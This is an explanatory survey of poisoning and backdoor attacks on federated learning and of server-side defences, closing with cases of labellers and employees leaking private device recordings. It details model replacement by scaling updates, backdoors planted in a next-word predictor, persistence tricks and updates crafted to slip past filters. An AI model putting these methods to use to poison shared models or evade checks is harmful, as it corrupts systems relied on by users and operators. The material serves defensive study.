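A hijacker can send updates that falsified data could not produce. In the emoji model from the first section, the single parameter was 2 and the learning rate was 0.5. If an attacker who can only falsify text removed every emoji, the client would compute a gradient of 2 and report a change of −1. No text can produce a lower number after one step, because text cannot contain fewer than zero emoji. A hijacker can report −1,000. In a model with millions of parameters, a hijacker can send any combination of changes, including ones that no data could produce. The hijacker can also pick a different learning rate, take more local steps, and adjust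 the attack each time the server sends a new model.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used this freedom for an attack they called model replacement. Let G be the current global model, X the model the attacker wants everyone to have, and w the attacker's weight in the average. The averaging rule gives:

new model = G + w · (attacker's model update) + H

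H is the weighted sum of all the other clients' model updates. The attacker sends (X − G)/w. Multiplying by w cancels the division, so:

new model = G + (X − G) + H = X + H

The result differs from X only by H. H is small late in training because honest clients have little left to improve, and their remaining changes reflect peculiarities of their own data and mostly cancel out.

In an example with ten equally weighted clients, each client's weight w is 0.1. The model has one parameter, whose current value G is 2, and the attacker wants to change it to X = 5. The attacker divides the desired change of 3 by w and sends 30. Five of the nine honest clients send +0.2 and four send −0.2, so their weighted sum H is 0.02 and the new model is 5.02. If the attacker had sent 3 without scaling it, the new model would have been 2.32. The attack is less accurate early in training, when honest updates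 tend to be larger and cancel out less. If all nine honest clients sent +4, H would be 3.6 and the new model would be 8.6, far from the attacker's target.

The attack's weakness is that the number it sends, 30, is 150 times as large as anything the honest clients sent. For a model with many parameters, a server can measure the size of an update by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a handwriting model with 30 clients per round and found that, in most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. If the server shrinks any update longer than a cap M to length M, an attacker with weight w can move the model by at most w · M in one round. With a cap of 10 and 30 equally weighted clients, that is about 0.33.

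The server can apply such a cap only if it can see or check individual model updates. Secure aggregation shows the server only their sum, so it can't inspect each update directly. The attacker may not know w, which the formula requires. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest raising the multiplier a little in each round and checking how well the returned model performs the backdoor. A multiplier below 1/w replaces the model only partly, but it still gave a high success rate in their tests.

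### Ruining the model or hiding something in it

An untargeted attack makes the model worse for everybody. The attacker can train a local model to raise the loss on ordinary examples, then scale up the resulting update. If the server simply averages the updates it receives, one such update can wreck the global model in a single round. A backdoor attack has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so the attacker usually starts from the current global model and trains a local copy on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples.

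Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or attacks that lower a model's general accuracy are easier to hide. Sun and colleagues studied backdoors because a drop in general accuracy shows up in the operator's tests, while the operator doesn't know which hidden behaviour to test for. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) counter in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a small drop can go unnoticed for a long time. If a model could have reached 85% accuracy and an attack holds it at 82%, the operator may conclude that 82% is the best it can do. A competitor could profit from the lost accuracy.

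### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. The first was an image classifier with 100 simulated clients, ten of them selected per round. The backdoor made it label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. The second was a next-word predictor trained on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, with 100 selected per round. The attacker wanted it to suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". These backdoors work without the attacker altering anyone's input. For example, any user who types the phrase triggers the second one.

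In the simplest test, one attacker took part in one round. The backdoor's success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, and normal accuracy did not suffer. An attacker who only poisoned the training data and ran the ordinary training code for one round failed to plant the backdoor. The attacker's multiplier was 100 in both tasks. In the image task, the server divided the sum by all 100 clients instead of the ten selected, so the multiplier was ten times what the worked example would suggest.

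An attacker with several clients gets more chances to take part in training. On the word task, controlling 8 of 80,000 clients was enough for an average success rate of 50%. An attacker using only poisoned data needed far more clients. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results section gives it as 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000.

To make the enlarged model update less conspicuous, the researchers added a second term to the attacker's loss:

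loss = α · (errors on normal and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) · (how unusual the model looks to the server's detector)

A lower α gives more weight to making the malicious update look normal. The method assumes the attacker knows how the detector works, which is a standard assumption in security research but may not hold for a company's private detector.

The image experiments favoured the attacker in two ways. Only the attacker's clients held pictures with the backdoor feature, and the success rate was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. Sun and colleagues removed the first advantage by letting honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs. They used digits written by 3,383 people and tried to make the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. Success depended largely on the attacker's share of the clients and fell off once that share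 dropped below 1%. Targeting more writers also made the attack harder, because the model had more exceptions to learn and honest clients held more examples that counteracted the attack.

### Inputs that honest clients rarely have

An attacker can avoid this correction by choosing inputs that almost nobody else holds. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The original training sets contained none of these examples. In simulations with 200 to 80,000 clients, the models learned these backdoors when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious.

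When the attack targeted rare inputs, falsifying the client's training data was often enough, and the attacker didn't need to write the model update by hand. A stronger version of the attack also changed the training process. After each stretch of local training, it moved the attacker's model back to within a fixed distance of the global model G, which kept the update below the server's size limit. This reduced the attacker's progress per round, but the attacker could make up for it by participating more often.

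As with traffic maps and patient records, honest data that covered the same inputs helped counter the attack. The attack weakened as honest clients received more of the rare images with correct labels, but it remained fairly strong when they held half of those images. People with unusual handwriting, clothing or vocabulary are therefore the most exposed, because few other clients have data that can correct errors about them.

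Wang and colleagues also proved two results about backdoors in general. First, if small changes to an input can fool a network, then small changes to the parameters of one of its layers can plant a backdoor, provided that layer meets a technical condition. Second, deciding whether a network's output ever differs from that of a correct reference is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This doesn't rule out tests that catch most backdoors in practice.

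### Lasting after the attacker leaves

A backdoor fades because honest clients keep changing the parameters that encode it, but it only has to survive until the operator chooses a final checkpoint. After that, every device keeps the same copy until the next release. The best time to attack is therefore late in training, when model replacement is also most accurate, although a client cannot choose the round in which the server selects it. In the Reddit task, backdoors planted in very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted as the model neared its final accuracy lasted a long time.

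In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) made backdoors last longer by placing them in parameters that honest clients rarely change. The attacker finds the few per cent of the global model's parameters that changed most in the previous round and sets the attack's changes to them to zero, so the backdoor uses only the remaining parameters. On next-word prediction, the backdoor stayed above 50% success for 67 rounds after the attacker left, compared with 11 for the ordinary attack. The server capped the size of model updates throughout. But the attacker took part in at least 40 rounds on a fixed schedule, which random client selection would not provide.

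Sixty-seven rounds is short compared with training runs of 500 to 10,000 rounds, but backdoors from later attacks have lasted longer. *SPA* (2025) kept a backdoor above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack, against a server with no defences. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested its attack against a server that filtered model updates. It removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds and found that its backdoor stayed strong while Neurotoxin's declined.

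*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor attack on surveillance cameras. Four simulated agencies trained a shared detector of crimes in video, and one of them relabelled crimes filmed in low light as normal. Like Neurotoxin, the attack changed only the parameters that training had altered least. Attacking in occasional rounds reduced normal accuracy by less than 2% and made the detector miss up to 57% of low-light crimes. The miss rate stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack. Attacking in every round raised the peak miss rate to 77% but reduced normal accuracy by 7.5%. At one setting, the miss rate then fell below 25% after 53 rounds, compared with 250 for the occasional attack.

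Detectors miss some crimes even without an attack, so the attacker may not be responsible for all of that 25%. The attacker in this study also held a large dataset, made up a quarter of the group and took part in every round. Those conditions fit a consortium of organisations much better than a fleet of phones.

### How many phones can an attacker hijack?

Much of the research on untargeted attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected that a quarter of the clients would be 250 million phones for a keyboard with about a billion installations. They argued that studies should assume control of at most 0.1% of clients for attackers who only falsify data and 0.01% for those who write model updates. The second limit is lower because writing updates requires breaking into each device.

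An attacker who wanted to control even 0.01% of a billion phones would need 100,000 of them, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's estimate of $25 for a cheap phone that can be modified. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with that much access to phones could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An insider at the app's maker might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server and have no need to pose as a client.

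They then tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 to 34,000 simulated clients, with 25 to 50 selected per round. When the server simply averaged the updates and 0.01% of clients sent malicious ones, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on small photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For handwritten characters, the paper reports a loss of 10 points in its introduction but about 2 in its results. When the server capped the size of updates, accuracy fell by about 1 point or less on all three datasets.

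The cap matters more than the paper's praise for plain averaging suggests. The researchers scored each attack by the best accuracy the model reached in any round. That suits an operator who saves every checkpoint and can return to a good one, but it hides any later collapse. Their rounds were also small, with only 50 clients each. If 0.01% of clients are hijacked, a round of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including an attacker, compared with 39% for a round of 5,000. Under plain averaging, one attacker with a large enough multiplier can ruin the model.

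Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, so their results do not settle the question for those attacks either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a 50% success rate with 8 malicious clients, or 0.01% of the total, which is the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic. However, there was no cap on the size of the updates those clients could send.

For groups of organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that use falsified data. They considered hand-written model updates too unlikely, because members sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. The four-agency experiment shows how much one member could do if that judgement about motives and security proved wrong.

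### TFLlib and the test under less convenient conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, extended the challenge to backdoors. Their framework, TFLlib, simulates 100 clients, of which between 1 and 10 are malicious, and selects ten at random in each round. The malicious clients can share information with each other but cannot see what honest clients send. The server uses ordinary federated averaging with no defence against poisoning.

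The researchers compared an ideal setting, with evenly distributed data, identical devices and reliable connections, with a practical one. In the practical setting clients hold different mixtures of labels, slower devices do less training, and some uploads never arrive. Six attacks went through both:

- Replace is the model replacement attack of 2018.
- EdgeCase uses the rare inputs of Wang and colleagues.
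- Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in seldom-changed parameters.
- DBA splits the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece.
- CerP has malicious clients craft their contributions together so that each looks harmless.
- A3FL keeps adapting the attack during training.

The tasks covered two image, two text and two tabular datasets. Only four of the attacks, not including CerP and A3FL, ran on the text and tabular data. Training lasted 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for the others. Chen and colleagues averaged each backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, because an unstable attack's rate might happen to be high in the final round. They also recorded how much the rate fluctuated and how normal accuracy changed.

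In the ideal setting several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. The practical setting separated them:

| Data | Attacks that failed or damaged normal accuracy | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | DBA, Replace and Neurotoxin had low success at every malicious share | EdgeCase, at little cost to normal accuracy |
| Shopping records | Replace mostly failed; DBA did well at one malicious share, where normal accuracy collapsed | No consistent success singled out |
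| Small photographs | Some successful attacks fluctuated widely | Several reached high success |
| Film reviews and news articles | No failure singled out | Several reached high success, the strongest at little cost to normal accuracy |

Adding malicious clients did not reliably help the attacker, and on the shopping records DBA's success rose and fell as their number grew. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier research overstated the danger but that backdoors remain a real threat. The text results matter most for operators of keyboards and chatbots, since the more realistic conditions did least to stop attacks on text.

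The failure of Replace is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues argue that a practical attacker should never enlarge a model update, because this damages normal accuracy, and they exclude enlargement from their threat model. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. Yet replacement depends on enlargement, and TFLlib's own description of Replace includes it. The paper does not give the multiplier. If the experiments left it out, they tested a much weaker attack than the 2018 attack.

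### The arithmetic of being selected

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of random selection with an example. Suppose an attack needs at least four malicious clients among the ten selected, with 99% probability. How many of the 100 clients must the attacker hijack? Their answer is 71, which is correct if each of the ten draws is independent, so that the server could pick the same client twice. A server that selects ten different clients follows another formula. With K hijacked clients,

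P(at least four) = 1 − Σⱼ C(K, j) · C(100 − K, 10 − j) / C(100, 10), for j = 0, 1, 2, 3

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sum is the chance of drawing zero, one, two or three hijacked clients. For K = 68 the result is 98.88% and for K = 69 it is 99.09%, so the attacker needs 69. This is lower than 71 because each honest client the server draws leaves a larger share of hijacked ones among those remaining.

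The correction barely affects their point that an attacker cannot count on a strong presence in any particular round, but few attackers need to. With only 10 hijacked clients, four or more appear together in 0.8% of rounds, or about four times in a 500-round training run. Model replacement needs only one hijacked client, and at least one of the 10 appears in 67% of rounds.

The paper's second example has the same limitation. It puts the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, since each client has a one in ten chance of selection per round, but this figure applies only to one particular client in five particular rounds. An attacker with ten clients will have at least one selected in each of the five rounds 13% of the time. Random selection makes an attack slower and less predictable, but a long training run offsets much of that protection by giving the attacker more chances.

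### What remains untested

TFLlib simulates so few clients that a single malicious one makes up 1% of the population, a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. When selected, that client supplies roughly a tenth of the average. An attacker would have a smaller share of a fleet of millions and far less weight in each round. Chen and colleagues also omit many details of the attacks, including the triggers and target labels, and they show the success rates as curves without exact values.

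The framework includes untargeted attacks, but the paper omits their results because they were incomplete. *XFED* (2026) tested untargeted attacks on a larger simulated population of 10,000 clients, with 1% selected per round. Against a server that filtered model updates, its damage score rose from 22 with 5% of clients malicious to 73 with 20% malicious, at which point the model was nearly unusable. In a fleet of a billion phones, those shares would be 50 million and 200 million phones.

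These studies all ran their experiments in simulation, and none documents an attack on a production federated system. The lack of a known case fits the view that such attacks are not worth carrying out, but it is weak evidence that none has happened. A well-made backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged, and where secure aggregation hides individual model updates, an operator who found a backdoor could not trace it to the client that sent it.

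## Filtering out malicious model updates

A single hostile client can defeat a server that simply averages model updates. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds the results. The attack in the proof resembles model replacement, except that the attacker also knows the other clients' updates and cancels them out, so the server computes exactly what the attacker chose. Researchers use the term "Byzantine" for a client that may send anything, after a classic problem about treacherous generals. A robust aggregation rule is one designed to withstand such clients.

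### Rules that limit a hostile sender

Suppose five clients report changes to one parameter. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and an attacker sends 50. The plain average is 10.8, although no honest client reported more than 1.1.

Norm clipping is the cap on an update's length described in the previous section. With a cap of 2, the server counts the 50 as 2 and the average is 1.2. Clipping takes very little computation because the server handles each update separately, but the operator needs to know how long honest updates usually are. In the handwriting experiment by Sun and colleagues, with one attacker in every round of 30 clients, a cap of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of normal accuracy. A cap of 5 stopped it only when the researchers also added a little random noise to the model.

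Clipping worked less well on other data. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments, where clipping with a cap of 10 left three backdoors with success rates of about 62%, 60% and 70%. Adding noise reduced the first two rates to 57% and 55% but also cut normal accuracy from 20% to 17%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues likewise found that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

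The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. For each one, the server sorts the values that clients sent, such as 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50. The median is the middle value, 1.0. The trimmed mean drops equal numbers of values from both ends and averages the rest. Dropping 0.9 and 50 gives an average of about 1.03. Both rules work only if most clients are honest, and for the trimmed mean the operator must also guess the number of attackers and drop at least that many values from each end. Both also need more memory than plain averaging, where the server can add each update to a running total and then delete it. A median requires all the values at once. At four bytes per number, 5,000 updates to a model with 10 million parameters take up 200 gigabytes.

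Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how well any such rule can do when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. For a broad class of simple models, the error cannot fall below the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where α is the hostile share of clients, n the number of examples per client and m the number of clients. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The first term is the attackers' contribution, and it shrinks when each client holds more data but not when more clients join.

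Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. It ignores distant updates when it scores each candidate, because two attackers can defeat a rule that simply chooses the update closest to all the others. One sends a remote update that drags the centre of the group away, and the other sends an update at the new centre. If n clients report and at most f are hostile, a candidate's Krum score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. In the example, with f = 1, each candidate has two neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and the attacker's scores about 4,800, so Krum returns 1.0.

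Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of malicious clients and n is the total. The honest updates must also be drawn independently from one distribution and vary little relative to the size of the true gradient. The server must compare every pair of updates, about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients. Krum also keeps only one client's update and discards the rest. Many practitioners prefer MultiKrum, a variant that averages several low-scoring updates, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

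All these rules judge clients only against each other. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server an independent reference by having the operator collect a small clean dataset, about 100 examples, and compute its own update g₀ from it in every round. Each client's update gᵢ then gets a trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀)

An update gets a trust score of 1 if it points in the same direction as the server's update, g₀, and 0 if it is at a right angle to g₀ or beyond. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀, then averages them, weighted by trust score. If g₀ is 1.0 in the example, the attacker's update of 50 has the same direction and gets a trust score of 1, but rescaling reduces it to 1.0. An update of −50 would have scored 0.

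FLTrust doesn't require the operator to estimate the number of attackers, and it adds roughly one client's worth of training per round. But the operator has to collect clean data that resembles the devices' data. The server can't train on the clean data alone, since a digit classifier trained that way misclassified 21% of test images, compared with 5% when clients took part. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage from any number of attackers, but only for simple loss functions. The bound gets looser with more parameters and tighter with more clean data, so 100 examples give little formal assurance for a model with millions of parameters.

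### When the outlier is honest

Now suppose all five clients are honest and send 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9. The fifth might be someone who uses far more emoji than the others, like client A in the first section. The correct average is 2.6.

| Rule | Four honest clients and an attacker sending 50 | Five honest clients, one sending 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Clipping with a cap of 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
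| Median | 1.0 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 1.03 | 1 |
| Krum with f = 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| FLTrust with g₀ = 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return the same result as if the fifth client had sent 1. So does FLTrust, because with a single parameter it returns the server's own update whenever the clients agree on the direction. The habits of the fifth client's user would affect FLTrust's result only if the server's clean dataset included similar people.

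A better rule would not solve this, because the same five numbers fit two situations. The right answer is 2.6 if everyone is honest and 1 if an attacker sent the 9. Any number the server chooses will be wrong by at least 0.8 in one of the two cases.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version of this argument. Let δ be the share of clients that may be hostile, and let ζ² limit how uneven the honest data is, measured as the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. For any training algorithm, there are sets of clients for which

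E‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ c · δ · ζ²

Here x is the final model, f is the average loss of the honest clients, c is a positive constant, and E averages over the algorithm's random choices. The gradient ∇f is zero at the best possible model, so the inequality means that training stops short of that model, even with more rounds or more computing power. In the five-client example, δ is 0.2 and ζ² is 10.24, so δζ² is about 2.05. The smallest squared error that the server can guarantee is 0.8² = 0.64, a little under a third of that.

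This is worse than the limit Yin and colleagues found for clients with similar data, where the attackers' effect shrinks as each client collects more examples. With uneven data, the effect remains however much each client collects, because the honest clients' data really differ.

The filters can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 20 honest clients, with some digits much rarer than others and each client holding different ones. Accuracy was 98.8% with plain averaging, but 89.9% with the Krum filter and 80.4% with the median filter. The models trained with the two filters had learned only the two or three most common digits. An attacker with access to an honest client's updates can exploit this weakness by copying them, without sending any abnormal updates. When 5 of 25 clients copied one honest client's updates, accuracy fell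 to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, compared with 92.7% with plain averaging.

Bucketing shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups such as pairs, and applies the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the original updates. It raised the median's accuracy to 95.6% without attackers and 78.6% against the copying attack. But if every attacker lands in a different pair, the share of corrupted inputs doubles. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping cannot guarantee more similar inputs in a given round, and proposes averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead. In experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues, the best results came from a form of clipping that limits each update's distance from a running estimate of the average. It kept 98.8% accuracy without attackers and 91.5% against the copying attack, but the operator has to set the distance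 limit by hand.

The lower bound describes the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues show when training can do better. If honest clients' gradients become more alike as the model improves, and all reach zero at the same model, a robust rule can still find that model, provided the share of hostile clients is small enough. Gradients behave this way when the model is large enough to fit every client's data at once, which they consider typical of real deployments. That seems doubtful for a keyboard, because if people in two regions continue the same phrase differently, no single model can fit both groups unless the region is one of its inputs.

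### Attacks designed around the filter

Honest updates vary, and an attacker can hide within that variation. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the hostile clients estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter, then all send μ − zσ, where z is a small number.

If a model has d parameters with the same spread σ, an honest update typically lies about σ√d from the mean, while a malicious update that shifts every parameter by zσ lies zσ√d away. When z is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the mean than a typical honest one, so a rule that rejects distant updates is less likely to reject it. The attackers' deviations also accumulate over the rounds because they all point the same way, while honest deviations point in different directions and largely cancel out. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes the same weakness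 in medians and trimmed means, which are computed one parameter at a time and so miss a shift that is small in each parameter but large in total.

Fang and colleagues took a more general approach, which Cao and colleagues describe and use in their tests. The attacker uses the server's rule to search for the malicious updates that push its output furthest in the opposite direction to honest training. Cao and colleagues made 20 of 100 clients malicious and trained a digit classifier on uneven data. An attack tailored to Krum raised its error rate from 10% to 91%. An attack tailored to the trimmed mean and median raised their error rates from 6% to 23% and 43%, respectively. FLTrust's error rate never exceeded 6%, even against an attack designed for it. That attack raised the median's error rate to 90%, far more than the attack tailored to the median did.

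Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested backdoor defences more strictly in *Hammer and Anvil*, using an attacker who knows the server's rule and its settings and sees every honest update before sending anything. They trained an image classifier with 20 clients and counted a defence as broken if the backdoor worked on at least half of the images containing the trigger. They also tested each filter together with fine-tuning, in which the server retrains the combined model on 2,000 clean images, fewer than the average client holds.

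| Filter | Hostile clients needed, filter alone | Hostile clients needed, with fine-tuning | Backdoor success with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 68% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% |
| Median of means, which takes the median of random groups' averages | 2 | 2 | 85% |
| FLAME, which groups updates by direction, then clips them and adds noise | 2 | More than 8 | 14% |
| Multi-Metrics, which keeps the 30% of updates that score best on three distance measures | 4 | More than 8 | 36% |

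Fine-tuning alone also failed against one hostile client. The combination works because a filter catches updates far from the rest, and fine-tuning removes backdoors that changed the model only slightly. An attacker whose updates are close enough to the honest ones to pass a good filter may plant a backdoor too weak to survive fine-tuning. The weaker filters let through changes large enough to survive fine-tuning.

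The three successful combinations reduced normal accuracy to between 75% and 80%, compared with about 83% for an undefended model. A backdoor that works 36% of the time could still be useful to an attacker. Fenaux and colleagues tested only image models. The three combinations also withstood four older attacks, including model replacement and Neurotoxin, but the researchers designed the tailored attacks themselves, so somebody else may find a better one. However, few real attackers would have so much information. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks needing honest clients' current updates are impractical, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest client and might then miss the deadline. Fenaux and colleagues chose the extreme case deliberately, as cryptographers do, because a defence that survives it should also survive weaker attackers.

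They also found a simpler way to defeat Multi-Metrics, which weights each selected update by the number of examples the client claims to hold. A client that passes the filter can claim an enormous number and dominate the average. Federated averaging uses the same weights, so a server that caps the length of updates must also cap or ignore these claims.

### What federated learning platforms offer

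Most software for federated learning includes none of these robust rules. Chen and colleagues compared fourteen platforms and found only three that listed a poisoning-robust rule. IBM's platform listed Krum. Flower and Alibaba's FedScope listed both Krum and Bulyan, which combines Krum-style selection with trimming. The eleven platforms that listed no such rule included Google's TensorFlow Federated and WeBank's FATE. Even on the three platforms that list one, the rule is optional, and an operator may never switch it on.

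The comparison probably understates the use of clipping. It lists no security guarantee for TensorFlow Federated, although Sun and colleagues published code for their clipping defence in that framework in 2019. It also lists differential privacy for twelve of the fourteen platforms, which usually involves clipping each update before adding noise. Whether this helps against poisoning depends on where the clipping happens, because a hijacker can skip any step that runs on a device they control.

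Chen and colleagues attribute the low uptake to complicated implementation, high computing costs and the need for extra infrastructure. Operators also have reason to avoid some defences because they reduce accuracy even when there is no attacker. In that setting, Cao and colleagues measured an error rate on small colour photographs of 16% with plain averaging, 25% with the median and 54% with Krum. Choosing between defences is also difficult because, as Raj and colleagues point out, researchers test them on different datasets, against different attacks and with different measures of success.

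Operators may also consider the risk too low to justify these drawbacks. Hijacking even a small share of a large phone fleet is expensive, and Sun and colleagues found that backdoors are weaker when attackers control few clients. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that federated learning is meant to work with untrusted devices, so its designers should expect some of them to be malicious. Fenaux and colleagues also argue that testing a defense against an average attacker reveals little about how it would perform against the worst one.

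The argument that the risk is low is much stronger for phones than for organisations. In a consortium of 20 hospitals, one compromised member supplies 5% of the updates in every round, the share that defeated Krum and clipping in tests by Fenaux and colleagues. The argument that filtering takes too many resources applies mainly to the elaborate filters. Clipping on the server takes little computation, and a well-chosen cap on update length prevents the crudest attacks, in which one enormous update replaces or ruins the model. Where secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server needs a cryptographic proof of each one's length.

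### Repairing a poisoned model

If an operator discovers an attack after training has moved on, subtracting the malicious update from the current model can make the model worse, because later honest updates may have already corrected part of the error. In the emoji example from the first section, client A's false report of +40 moved the shared guess from 2 to 6, when the true average was 2.8. Suppose all three clients are honest in the next round, and their updates bring the guess down to 4.4. If the operator now subtracts the 4 that A's false report added, the guess becomes 0.4, which is further from the true average than 4.4 was.

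Rollback avoids this by returning to a checkpoint saved before the attack. If the checkpoint's value is 2, an honest round then gives 2.4. The operator loses all the honest work since that checkpoint. They also have to know when the attack began, which is hard to tell for a backdoor that leaves normal accuracy unchanged. If the attacker is still among the clients, they can attack again. Devices that have already received the bad model also need a replacement release.

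Retraining from the start without the attacker's clients is the most thorough option. A phone model that takes one to ten days to train can be rebuilt this way, but this means using people's phones again, and some of the original text may no longer be on them. The operator also has to know which clients to exclude. A consortium knows its members by name, but the operator of a phone fleet may keep no identifiers. In that case, the operator can only retrain with a stricter filter, which may not stop the same attacker.

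Researchers have looked for ways to remove one client's influence with less retraining. In a method called FedRecover, the server stores past updates and uses them to estimate what the remaining clients would have sent if the attacker had never taken part, so the clients repeat little of their training. Chen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the method performed well on simple, balanced images of digits and clothing but poorly on more varied colour photographs. The stored updates can also reveal the clients' private data.

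Fine-tuning on clean data does not require a list of suspected clients or a stored training history. Tests by Fenaux and colleagues suggest that it can remove a weak backdoor, but when one hostile client enlarged its updates throughout training, its backdoor still worked 87% of the time after fine-tuning. An operator who had not filtered updates during training therefore could not rely on fine-tuning to clean the model later.

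## Recordings and telemetry kept in the operator's central store

When an operator pools raw recordings, the staff who check them for poisoned examples can also see inside customers' garages and living rooms. Getting private data out of such a store doesn't require a machine-learning attack. In the documented cases, people with legitimate access passed recordings around, engineers left the storage open to outsiders, or the company sold the data.

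### From sensor to deletion

A robot vacuum that encounters an object it cannot classify might save a ten-second video clip. In a typical pooled system, different people can see the clip at each step.

| Step | What happens to the clip | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The vacuum saves it in its own memory | The household, and anyone who has taken control of the vacuum |
| Upload | Software sends it over the internet | An eavesdropper, if the encryption is missing or badly configured |
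| Storage | A server files it with a device number, a time and often a location | The operator's engineers, and anyone who obtains their passwords or keys |
| Labelling | A person draws boxes around the objects and names them | Labellers and their supervisors, at the operator or at a contractor |
| Training | Engineers copy the labelled clip into a dataset | Everyone with access to that dataset |
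| Deletion | The operator erases the original | Anyone who still has a backup, a copy of the dataset or a screenshot |

Encryption can protect a video clip during upload and storage, but a human labeller has to see the footage to label it. Gboard can train on encrypted uploads inside secure hardware partly because typed text needs no human labels. The operator can also delete only the copies it knows about, so others may remain after a deletion.

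### Labellers who shared what they saw

iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum, gave modified development robots to employees and paid testers and used the recordings to train its object recognition. It sent about two million images to Scale AI, a company that hires labellers around the world, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared* (2022). In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela posted some of them in Facebook and Discord groups where they discussed their work. Journalists obtained 15. One shows a woman sitting on a toilet, and another shows a boy of about eight or nine whose face is visible.

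Fifteen images out of two million is about one in 130,000. Even if labellers had handled 99.999% of the images properly, 20 would have leaked. The true number of leaked images may be higher, because interviews with labellers for MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) suggested that other sensitive pictures had reached the internet.

iRobot replied that the pictures came from test units, never from customers' robots, and that every participant had signed an agreement. The robots carried a sticker about video recording, and the company had advised participants to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the rooms being cleaned. iRobot and Scale AI both said that sharing the images broke their agreements, and iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. Its chief executive defended the labelling itself as necessary for training.

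Testers gave MIT Technology Review copies of the agreements they had signed. The main agreement mentioned machine learning and object detection, but not that other people would look at the pictures. iRobot replied that tests involving labelled images had their own terms. One tester, an engineer, had expected people to check the exceptional cases but was surprised by how much those people saw.

Using employees instead of contractors does not remove the risk. Tesla moved its labelling in-house because it was unhappy with a contractor's accuracy. Nine former Tesla workers later told Reuters that groups of employees had shared customers' recordings on the company's messaging system between 2019 and 2022 (*Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars*, The National, 2023). The clips included a naked man approaching a car and a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Managers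 sometimes cracked down on posts in public channels, but the sharing continued in private chats.

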